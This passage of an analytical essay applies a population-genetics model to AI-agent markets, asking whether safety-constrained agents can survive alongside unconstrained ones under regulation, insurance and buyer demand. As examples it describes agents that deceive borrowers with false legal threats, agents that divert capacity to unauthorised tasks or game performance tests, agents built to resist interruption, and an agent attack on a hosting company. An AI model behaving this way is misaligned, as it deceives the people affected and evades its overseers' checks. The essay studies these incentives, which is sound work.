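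This result depends on sales effort being scarce. Unlike an insect, which can lay each egg only once, a developer can offer the same software to every lender at almost no extra cost. If unconstrained developers can bid for every contract in both segments, the sorting disappears. The sorting will last longer if entering the regulated segment requires something expensive, such as an audit or a sales team that knows how banks' compliance departments work.

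### The agent in the middle

The calculations so far allow only two types of agent, but a developer can also build a partly constrained one. *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models* (Kisdi, 2001) shows that whether two specialists can coexist depends on how well a compromise between them performs.

In the worked example, with the two types settled at two thirds and one third, a third agent can enter the market if 0.25 times its w in the regulated segment plus 0.75 times its w in the open segment exceeds 1, where each w is measured relative to the unconstrained agent. An agent that hints at a lawsuit but never threatens one outright might meet this condition. If regulated lenders value it nearly as much as the honest agent, its w there might be 1.2. If it collects almost as much as the bluffing agent, its w in the open segment might be 0.97. The total is then about 1.03, so it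 spreads. By the same kind of calculation, neither original type can return once it has taken over.

If regulators treat hints almost as severely as threats, and borrowers ignore hints, the compromise might have a w of 1.1 in the regulated segment and 0.94 in the open one. Its total is then 0.98, so it fails. Kisdi showed that a single intermediate type still takes over eventually in the borderline case, where a compromise loses exactly as much in one segment as it gains in the other. Here that would be an agent two thirds of the way from the bluffing agent to the honest one.

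Separate segments are more likely to preserve a constraint if partial compliance has little value to anyone. A regulator who counts any false statement as a violation leaves no room for partial compliance, but if the regulator fines lenders in proportion to how misleading their messages are, many lenders may end up misleading customers through hints.

### Fixed budgets and moving budgets

Levene assumed that each habitat sends out a fixed number of adults, however many larvae survive. Biologists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, a habitat in which more larvae survive sends out more adults. In a market, selection is soft if each segment's spending stays fixed however well its agents perform, and hard if money moves to the segments whose agents produce the most.

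Hard selection changes the formula. Suppose unconstrained agents produce equally much in both segments. Then constrained spending across the market is proportional to p times the sum of c·w, and unconstrained spending is proportional to 1 − p. Calling the sum W,

new p = p·W / (p·W + 1 − p)

This is the formula for a single uniform market with relative fitness W, so only one of the two types can spread when rare. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra attribute this case, in which the types cannot coexist, to Dempster (1955).

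Under hard selection, constrained agents eventually take the whole market in the worked example because W = 1.02. If the open segment's w falls to 0.86, W is 0.992 and they eventually disappear. With fixed budgets, the change is more gradual. Constrained agents settle at 67 per cent of the market when the open segment's w is 0.90, 39 per cent at 0.89 and 17 per cent at 0.88, and they disappear at 0.871.

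Fixed budgets don't make it easier for a rare constrained agent to get started, since the average of w must exceed 1 with or without them. But they do keep an ordinary change in w from giving one type of agent the whole market. They also keep the open segment from gaining weight in the average just because agents produce more there, which matters if segments grow at different rates.

Budgets may also respond only partly to output. Suppose a segment whose agents produce 10 per cent more gets about 5 per cent more money. In the worked example, this narrows the range for coexistence from 0.871–0.910 to 0.871–0.893. The value 0.9 falls outside the range once a 10 per cent rise in output raises the budget by more than about 3 per cent.

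Biologists took a long time to confirm the difference between hard and soft selection in the laboratory. *Killing them softly* (Vale, 2013) describes an experiment in which Graham Bell kept a mixture of strains of the alga *Chlamydomonas* in a varied environment for 50 generations. The strains stayed diverse whether selection was hard or soft. Vale suggests that 50 generations may have been too few, or that the environment, a mixture of nutrients, lacked the separate patches that the theory assumes. Gallet, Froissart and Ravigné (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of the impact of hard and soft selection regimes*, grew mixed populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in separate habitats. Soft selection slowed the loss of the weaker type and could even protect it in the long term by giving rare types an advantage. A review of the work, *Experimental test of the conditions of maintenance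 of polymorphism*, describes the result as convincing and notes that most earlier tests had failed.

### Which kind of selection fits spending on AI?

Vale points out that soft and hard selection differ in when numbers are limited. Selection tends to be soft if something limits each local population before it mixes with the others, and is hard if the limit falls on the whole population after mixing. He adds that selection also becomes hard if local populations send out different numbers of individuals, whatever the timing of the limit.

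A bank's spending on debt collection looks soft by this standard. The bank sets a budget for recovering its overdue debt, usually a year ahead, and won't cut it just because agents are doing well in online retail. If its regulator forbids false threats, the bank still has to collect the debt, so it pays the best agent that complies.

Over time, money can move between segments in several ways. A lender whose agents bluff may recover more, offer cheaper loans and take customers from lenders whose agents don't. In that case, the regulated segment would shrink even if every lender kept a fixed collection budget per loan. Companies also give more work to agents that have performed well, especially in uses with no natural limit, such as writing software or advertising. And developers tend to spend their research money where they expect the most revenue, so the next generation of agents may suit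 the open segment better than the regulated one.

Soft selection is probably a good description of a single budget year in a sector with a fixed amount of work, but a poor one of a decade in which companies are still deciding what to use agents for. How well it fits depends on how much a segment's spending rises when its agents get better. In principle, researchers could estimate this from purchasing records by checking whether departments whose agents improved received larger budgets the next year.

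### Do different markets really select different agents?

All of this assumes that w differs between markets, so that the kind of agent that wins in one loses in another. Pilgrim and colleagues tested something close to this in their simulated market. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

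Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and length cost nothing. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or piece of a word) cost 1 unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and the model replaced it by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule or how they were doing, so they couldn't have worked out what would be profitable.

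Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined errors. It fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for tokens, where the agents also cut their output by about half. Every run of the first market ended with higher accuracy than every run of the second. The surviving prompts fit this pattern, with phrases such as "Double-check your calculations" in the first market and "Silence is mandatory" in the second.

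To isolate the effect of rewriting the prompts, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without money, in which two agents chosen at random left each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the model may tend to rewrite prompts in ways that encourage more careful work. If so, selection explains only part of the 94 per cent result. The drop to 10 per cent is stronger evidence of selection's effect, because any such tendency would have raised accuracy.

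The payment rules also allow a rough estimate of how each kind of agent would do in the wrong market. No agent knows which market it is in, so there is no reason to expect it to behave differently after a move. The accurate agents used an average of 443 tokens per answer, so in the token market they would lose about 343 units a round and go bankrupt in the third. The terse agents, right only a tenth of the time, would lose about 350 units a round in the market with fines for errors, and would usually be bankrupt by the third round too. These differences are far larger than the 1.3 and 0.9 in the worked example, so fixed shares of the two markets would probably support both kinds easily. Few real lenders would impose such severe penalties for choosing the wrong agent.

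Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nobody paid for wrong answers. This model needs to write out its working to get long multiplication right, so agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes. A safety constraint could disappear in the same way. If lenders in an open segment pay only for speed, they may end up with agents that skip checking whether a threat is true, even if none of them wanted an agent that lies.

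Agents can also specialise as they learn. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) describes a simulation in which identical learners competed to make predictions and came to favour different conditions. They scored above 0.30 on a specialisation index from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.13 for chance. But they were simple statistical learners, not language models, and Li argues that the effect requires winner-take-all competition.

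The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues ran only one market at a time, so it confirms the premise of Levene's model but doesn't test its conclusion. No agent moved between markets, and no market charged for both errors and tokens, a combination that Pilgrim and colleagues suggest as a follow-up. A test of coexistence would run both markets side by side and fill every vacancy from a shared pool of prompts. Selection would be soft if each market kept a fixed number of places, and hard if the more profitable market could take places from the other. The experimenters could then start with a single accurate agent among terse ones, or the reverse, and see whether its descendants spread.

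## Regulated sectors as a niche

In Levene's model, a segment protects constrained agents best if a rule shuts their rivals out of it. American debt collection seems to have such a rule already. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids firms that collect debts owed to others to threaten legal action they don't intend to take. Lenders that collect their own debts are mostly outside the act, but general bans on deceptive practices cover them. Borrowers still complain about false threats, so a law alone is not enough to give honest agents a niche.

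### When a legal duty raises w

A legal duty helps constrained agents only if it governs how an agent behaves and somebody enforces it against rivals that ignore it.

Suppose a lender cares only about the money it keeps, so w is the amount it keeps with the honest agent divided by the amount it keeps with the bluffing agent. The honest agent collects $27 of every $100 overdue and the bluffing agent collects $30, so w is 0.9. A regulator then requires every lender to file a safety report that costs $1 per $100 overdue. The lender now keeps $26 or $29, and w falls to 0.897. Because the report costs the same with either agent, the documentation requirement puts the honest agent at a slightly greater disadvantage.

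A fine for false threats helps a safety-constrained agent if the fine is likely enough. Bluffing brings a lender with $10 million overdue an extra $300,000 a year, so it stops being worthwhile once the expected fine exceeds that. The expected fine must be about $920,000 to raise w to 1.3, the value for regulated lenders in the worked example of Levene's model.

| Chance of a fine in a year | Fine that raises w to 1 | Fine that raises w to 1.3 |
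|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.6 million | $1.8 million |
| 5% | $6 million | $18 million |
| 1% | $30 million | $92 million |

Bad publicity and lawsuits by borrowers would add to the cost of being caught. Documentation can also help indirectly, because a fine becomes more likely if the report includes every message the agent sent and an official reads a sample.

### Medical devices and clinical software

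Software that diagnoses or treats patients is generally a medical device in American law, and its maker usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Most makers get it through 510(k) clearance, by showing that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a separate review. In 2018 the FDA used that route to authorise IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the program correctly identified 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of patients without it.

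This comes close to meeting both conditions. The maker has to show how the program performs on patients, and a rival that skips the review cannot lawfully sell its product for the same purpose. The maker also needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes in advance. It would therefore often have to ask the FDA before deleting a safety rule, whereas a developer of debt-collection agents can delete one in the next update.

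The FDA reviews only the use that the maker declares. An agent that reads scans accurately might also steer the clinic towards profitable follow-up tests, and a review of its accuracy would probably not detect that. A 510(k) application may also rely on a comparison with an older product instead of a new clinical trial, so the new product can have the same weaknesses as the older one. Medical device law therefore creates a niche for agents that are accurate at a declared task, but it does much less for an agent whose developer has trained it to put patients' interests ahead of the clinic's revenue.

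Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to a doctor is not regulated as a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently rather than rely mainly on the software. An agent that explains its advice and leaves the decision to a doctor can therefore reach the market without regulatory review, while one that treats patients by itself cannot. The alignment tax may be negative here, because these constraints save the developer months of work.

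But a developer can meet these conditions largely by how it designs and labels the product. If a hurried doctor accepts every recommendation unread, the explanation doesn't restrain the agent. In January 2026 the FDA also revised its guidance to let more software of this kind go without review, including some programs that offer only a single recommendation. That makes the exemption easier to get, which reduces the advantage of an agent that presents several options and explains each one.

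### Banking

American bank supervisors have long issued guidance on the mathematical models banks use, such as formulas that predict which borrowers will repay. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice as testing a model before use, monitoring it afterwards, and having it challenged by independent experts with enough standing to force changes. It covers models bought from vendors, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

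For AI agents, the guidance meets neither condition. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. If a bank buys a product that scores borrowers with a statistical model and writes to them with an agent, the guidance applies to the scores but not to any threats the agent makes. Even where the guidance applies, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

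In November the OCC went further on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may consider which actions a bank lets an agent take, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* adds that the OCC considers oversight inadequate if the reviewer merely clicks a button. The OCC also recognises that misleading output in collections, among other uses, can break consumer law, and that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

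The framework is about conduct, which should suit the honest agent. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) also describes its illustrative scale of four risk tiers. The most critical tier is for agents that act with significant autonomy and can affect customers or their money. A debt-collection agent that writes to borrowers unsupervised would presumably fall there, while one whose messages a person approves might rank lower and need fewer controls. A bank could then save money on compliance by choosing the more constrained agent.

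However, the framework sets no enforceable standards. An examiner can only use it to judge how a bank is meeting its existing obligations. A bluffing agent with a documented purpose, a named owner and a working off switch could look well managed to anyone who hadn't read its messages. Many of the controls, such as limits on payments and account access, also protect the bank, which would want them anyway. Borrowers depend on the older law against deception and on whether examiners look for breaches of it.

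Examiners seem to be looking more closely at agents. People interviewed by Reuters say the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC have been asking banks what limits they place on AI systems, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut an agent down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). A bank will find these questions easier to answer if its agent keeps good records and stays within narrow permissions. That probably gives banks some reason to choose such an agent, but a much weaker one than a rule against using agents without these features would.

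### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to dividing the market by law. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and education. An agent that decides who gets a loan is on the list, but one that collects the debt generally isn't. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, which has applied since February 2025, might cover false threats if they cause significant harm.

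Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and keep logs. They will also have to make the systems suitably accurate and design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. These last two duties concern what the systems do, and a developer could not honestly claim to meet them with an agent built to resist interruption.

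For most uses in Annex III, though, the developer assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. Outside bodies examine many of the medical devices and other products that already needed independent approval. National authorities can inspect any high-risk system once it is on sale. In Germany the Federal Network Agency is the main authority, and the financial regulator BaFin oversees AI in regulated financial services, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

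A less constrained loan agent could therefore enter the market on its developer's word and stay until an authority tested it. Adding a token human reviewer would not necessarily take it out of the high-risk category because, under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system's actual influence on a decision matters even if a person formally makes it.

Breaches of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a developer gained €300,000 a year by ignoring a duty, a 2 per cent annual chance of a €15 million fine would cancel the gain, so the maximum is high enough to matter even with little enforcement. The duties have not started to apply, so nobody yet knows how often authorities will impose fines near the maximum.

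### The 2026 delay

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. EU lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, so further delays in the standards would not move them automatically.

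A single delay of this kind does little lasting damage to constrained agents if developers are still selling them when it ends. Suppose that, among lenders in Annex III's credit category, w is 0.9 per quarter without the duties and 1.3 with them, and that no agents move in from other segments. Constrained agents that held half of this segment in August 2026 would hold about 36 per cent by December 2027, compared with 80 per cent if the duties had been in force. Once the duties began, constrained agents would regain half the segment in a little over six months. But if developers expect another delay and drop the constraint to save money, few constrained agents will be left in the segment when the duties begin.

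Systems already on sale are a more lasting problem. A high-risk system that enters the market before the new dates falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer of unconstrained agents therefore has a reason to launch by December 2027 and avoid major changes after that. This would protect it for long only if its product stayed competitive without such changes. Developers often replace the models that software agents depend on, so the length of the protection will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

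Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. If she is right, pressure to weaken the duties will return before they take effect. The Omnibus took less than eight months to go from proposal to law.

### Federal override in the United States

State AI laws could also create market segments, and the Trump administration has been trying to limit those laws for a year. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these moves is a statute.

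Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as lending and hiring to take reasonable care against discrimination. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled or the law had taken effect, the state replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice. The legal challenge may have contributed to the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado thus replaced a duty about conduct with one that an agent can meet by sending a standard message, whether or not it is safety-constrained.

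Congress has so far passed no general override of state AI laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses in November, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own provisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

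Even the original bill kept states' power to regulate companies that use AI, as distinct from those that develop it. A state rule about how lenders may use AI agents to collect debts would probably have survived. In November, state governors asked for a similar division, with the federal government handling national risks and the states handling AI in areas they already oversee. State rules for a sector therefore look safer from federal override than state rules for developers, although courts could still read the word "developer" broadly.

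Bank supervision is easier to change than any of these laws because changing it takes no vote in Congress. The agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance in a day, after it had lasted fifteen years. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general now want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The honest agent could gain from a change of administration as quickly as it lost from the last one, so bank supervision is a weak basis for a ten-year investment.

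### Rules for a sector and rules for everyone

A sector rule raises w in one segment, while an economy-wide rule changes the alignment tax in every segment. The FRONTIER Act is economy-wide, as is Illinois SB 315 at the state level. The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, whoever their customers are, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

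In the worked example of Levene's model, constrained agents die out if w in the open segment falls to 0.85. An economy-wide rule that raised w by only 3 per cent everywhere would prevent this by lifting its average from 0.985 to about 1.015. A sector rule would have to raise w among the regulated lenders from 1.3 to 1.4 to have the same effect. Small improvements that reach a large open market can therefore matter more than strict rules in a small regulated one.

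An economy-wide rule creates no niche, however, because it doesn't make one group of buyers differ from another. Unless it raises w above 1 on average, it only slows exclusion. A rule that covers only some developers can also raise the alignment tax. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out small companies, including those that adapt somebody else's model, so large constrained developers may pay for audits while small unconstrained ones don't.

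### Do compliance costs just favour large developers?

A common objection is that regulation favors large companies. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued at a December 2026 panel that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses and may lead some services to withdraw (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If companies succeed in a regulated sector only because they can afford the lawyers, their agents are not necessarily safer.

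Suppose that complying costs every developer $2 million a year. A constrained developer with $10 million in revenue spends 20 per cent of it on compliance, while an unconstrained rival with $100 million spends 2 per cent. If growth depends on the remaining revenue, a w of 1.2 before these costs becomes 1.2 × 0.8 / 0.98 = 0.98, and the niche disappears. This is a real danger where the duties consist mostly of paperwork, because the large unconstrained developer can pay for compliance and keep selling the same agent.

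Where the duty concerns conduct, an agent must meet it whatever the size of its developer. The large developer has to sell agents that don't make false threats, so the borrower is protected whether or not the small developer survives. The objection is therefore about which companies will sell constrained agents. That matters for competition and prices, and perhaps for how hard the remaining companies will later lobby against the rule, but the constraint stays in the market.

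Fixed costs can even help by keeping opportunists out, since a developer must pay for an audit or clearance before it can compete for regulated customers. They are a weaker barrier for a large developer, which can spread them over many sales.

Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small companies without relaxing the rules on agents' conduct. The Omnibus simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized businesses and for somewhat larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The paperwork added costs but did little to favour constrained agents. Exempting small companies from the conduct rules would be a mistake, because a small developer of bluffing agents could then undercut every honest agent in the sector.

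## Risk-averse enterprises as a niche

A company that no regulator watches closely may still avoid a bluffing agent because it fears lawsuits, lost customers and bad press. Enough such companies could form a niche for safer agents without any new law. For that to happen, incidents have to hurt the company that deploys the agent. The company also has to be able to tell safer agents from riskier ones and accept a higher price or weaker results to get a safer one.

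### From an incident to a purchase

Some incidents do cost the company that deployed the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline owed only about C$800, but the case made news around the world.

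Whether such risks raise w above 1 depends on how large the loss could be. The lender with $10 million overdue collects $2.7 million a year with the honest agent and $3 million with the bluffing one. Suppose a scandal over false threats would cost it $5 million, and the yearly chance of one is 8 per cent with the bluffing agent and 1 per cent with the honest agent, which can still make mistakes. After subtracting the expected loss, the lender keeps $2.65 million with the honest agent and $2.6 million with the bluffing one, so w is 1.02. If a scandal would cost only $2 million, w is 0.94. A famous bank might therefore belong to the niche while an obscure buyer of old debts does not. For w to reach 1.3, as among the regulated lenders in the Levene example, a scandal would have to cost nearly $13 million, more than the borrowers owe.

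Lenders will find it hard to tell honest agents from bluffing ones, because a lender sees how much an agent collects every month but may not see a scandal for years. If the chance of a scandal is 8 per cent a year, 78 per cent of lenders with bluffing agents would get through three years without one, and would collect an extra $300,000 in each of those years. Every developer can claim that its agent is honest. A lender that tries several of these agents and renews the contracts of those that collect the most will tend to keep the bluffing agents, even if it wants an honest one.

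Reading the messages solves much of this problem. If one message in 200 contains a false threat, a reviewer who reads 100 random messages has a 61 per cent chance of finding none, but one who reads 1,000 will almost certainly find some. Checking is harder when the misconduct leaves no trace in the text, such as when an agent quietly skips a security check.

Even a lender that can identify the honest agent may not buy it, because the manager who picks the agent gets credit for the money it collects, while the legal department deals with any scandal. A risk-averse lender can also keep using people, or buy the bluffing agent and require an employee to approve any message that mentions a court. With that rule, the agent counts as constrained and the borrower is safer, but the developer of the honest agent earns nothing.

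### Competition among companies that use AI

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more hopeful result for the companies that deploy AI than one might expect, given that competition between lenders could wear down their caution. The result is less hopeful for the developers that supply the AI.

In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies a language model to several firms that sell similar products. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents. For instance, a travel agency's chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. The developer and the firms can both make accidents rarer by buying more safety training data. The developer buys first. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the developer, buys its own safety data and chooses how much to sell.

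A firm's cost per unit sold is a + b / N^β. Here N is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model, counting the developer's data at a discount because it is less relevant to the firm's task. The term b is the cost of accidents when there is little such data, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. Each firm buys data until the last batch costs as much as it saves, which gives

N = (β × b × A / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

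where λ is the price of data and A is how much a firm's profit rises when its unit cost falls.

A is larger for one firm acting alone than for the industry as a whole, because a firm with lower costs also takes customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry. With five firms, β equal to 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm uses about 53 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With two firms, the excess is about 15 per cent.

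Competing firms are more careful than a cartel would be, but they may become less careful as more rivals arrive. Each firm sells less in a crowded market, so it has less to gain from lower costs. With the same numbers, each of five firms uses about 17 per cent less safety data than each of two.

The developer has weaker reasons to invest in safety. In the main version of the model, only the deploying firms pay for accidents, so the developer profits from safety only through higher fees. It must also split that gain with each firm it negotiates with. Suppose it charges a subscription, captures half the gain, and its data carries over only moderately well to the firms' tasks (an exponent of 0.5). As long as the firms also buy their own data, the developer invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would jointly benefit from paying it to do more, but each bargains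 separately. If Tsoy is right, cautious companies will do more to support limits they set themselves than limits a developer trains into the underlying model.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more data. The model also defines safety in terms of the firm's own costs. More safety data brings the AI closer to whatever behaviour costs the firm least, so if bluffing is profitable, better training would make the AI bluff more reliably. Tsoy's firms are also identical and choose the same level of safety. The model therefore helps to explain why companies might spend money to avoid embarrassment, but it can't show whether careful and careless companies would settle into separate segments.

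### Risks that all companies share

Some accidents harm companies that had no part in choosing the agent. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pinter studies whether market prices can restrain agents when the damage may fall on the whole economy.

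In this model, firms give computing capacity to an AI agent, which uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task. For example, a coding agent might look for ways to pass its performance tests without writing the software. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a score that only the unauthorised task improves. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a shared loss that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely.

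Prices indirectly limit how much capacity agents divert from a firm's work. Diversion leaves employees with less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since the agent cares partly about profit, it moves some capacity back to the firm's work.

The common loss weakens this restraint because it reduces the firm's profit but not the agent's score. The agent diverts capacity up to the point where

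m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

where b is the diverted capacity, m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after the common loss, and ψ and b₀ describe how much the agent values the score. If ψ is 20, b₀ is 10, and another unit of useful work earns 1, the agent diverts 10 units when there is no risk of a common loss. If there is a 40 per cent chance of losing half of all income, m falls to 0.8 and the agent diverts 15 units. That extra diversion makes the loss likelier still, so the same economy can settle either at low diversion with high profits or at high diversion with low ones.

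Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values and found a single outcome with relatively little diversion. Pinter presents this as exploratory, and AI models' estimates of how badly AI agents might behave are weak evidence.

When all firms spend more on verifying what their agents do, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off. No single firm has a reason to spend enough on verification, since each treats the shared risk as something it can't change.

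Pinter's market discipline also differs from customers choosing safer agents, because it works through the agent's own interest in profit and leaves the agent's aims unchanged. Wages would not restrain an agent that cared nothing for its owner's profit. So neither model gives much reason to expect companies to pay for constraints that mainly protect outsiders.

### Insurers

An insurer can notice rare incidents sooner than a lender. A lender with a bluffing agent expects a scandal about once in twelve years, but an insurer with a hundred such customers sees about eight a year. If the insurer can trace the scandals to the type of agent, it has to charge at least $400,000 a year to cover the bluffing agent in the earlier example and $50,000 to cover the honest one. The lender then pays a premium every year instead of risking a rare loss, and the manager who chooses the agent sees the difference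 in the budget.

Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI instead. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use for general business liability, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Its form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes only cover for personal and advertising injury. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote an "absolute" exclusion of any actual or alleged use of AI for policies that protect directors and professionals.

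An insurance exclusion for AI incidents leaves a lender to pay for them itself, which should make an agent with fewer incidents more attractive. But the exclusion applies equally to honest and bluffing agents, so it may mainly lead a risk-averse lender to keep using people.

Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover claims when a system performs worse than it did in Armilla's assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links certification to insurance through AIUC-1, a standard for testing agents in areas such as security, safety and reliability.

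These products favour constrained agents only if the insurer tests for the constraint. An agent that made false threats from the start has not deteriorated, so a policy against deterioration gives its owner no reason to replace it. Insurers also set prices based on claims, so a frightened borrower who never complains costs them nothing. They also cannot easily cover a failure that hits many customers at once, which could happen when thousands of companies use the same underlying model. Private insurance will probably do least about the common loss in Pinter's model.

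### What companies buy

Spending records should show whether companies favour cautious developers. Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and expense software, tracks its customers' payments to AI companies. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), 44.8 per cent of these businesses paid Anthropic in October and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. Anthropic had taken the lead in April, by 34.4 per cent to 32.3 per cent, according to the newsletter item *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*. Anthropic presents itself as especially safety-minded, so one could read its lead as evidence that companies pay for restraint.

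A likelier explanation is that programmers prefer Anthropic's models. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. SemiAnalysis, a research company, estimates that coding brings in over 70 per cent of the two developers' recurring revenue. Buyers might choose Anthropic for good code or for a cautious agent, and Ramp's figures don't show which.

Ramp's customers also don't represent the whole American economy, since many are technology and growth companies, as *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, points out. One per cent of the businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from them. These companies spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company spends $16.32. Most of the big spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies,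 so a cautious old bank may barely affect the totals even if it has strong preferences.

The ranking changes with the sample. In an earlier survey by the venture capital firm a16z, reported in its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, OpenAI still had about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models.

Databricks, a data software company, bases its AI index on anonymised traffic from Unity Gateway, its service for passing companies' requests to many different models. The sample covers more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. If open-weight models stood for unconstrained agents and all other models for constrained ones, w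 would be about 0.65 a month, and at that rate constrained agents would fall to 1 per cent of the traffic in about a year.

That reading would be wrong for two reasons. First, whether a model's weights are open does not determine how constrained its agents are. Anyone can alter a model whose weights are released, but the released version usually comes with safety training, and a bank can add limits that no supplier can later remove in an update. A closed model can also run an agent with hardly any restrictions. Second, the figures count tokens rather than spending, and open-weight tokens are cheap.

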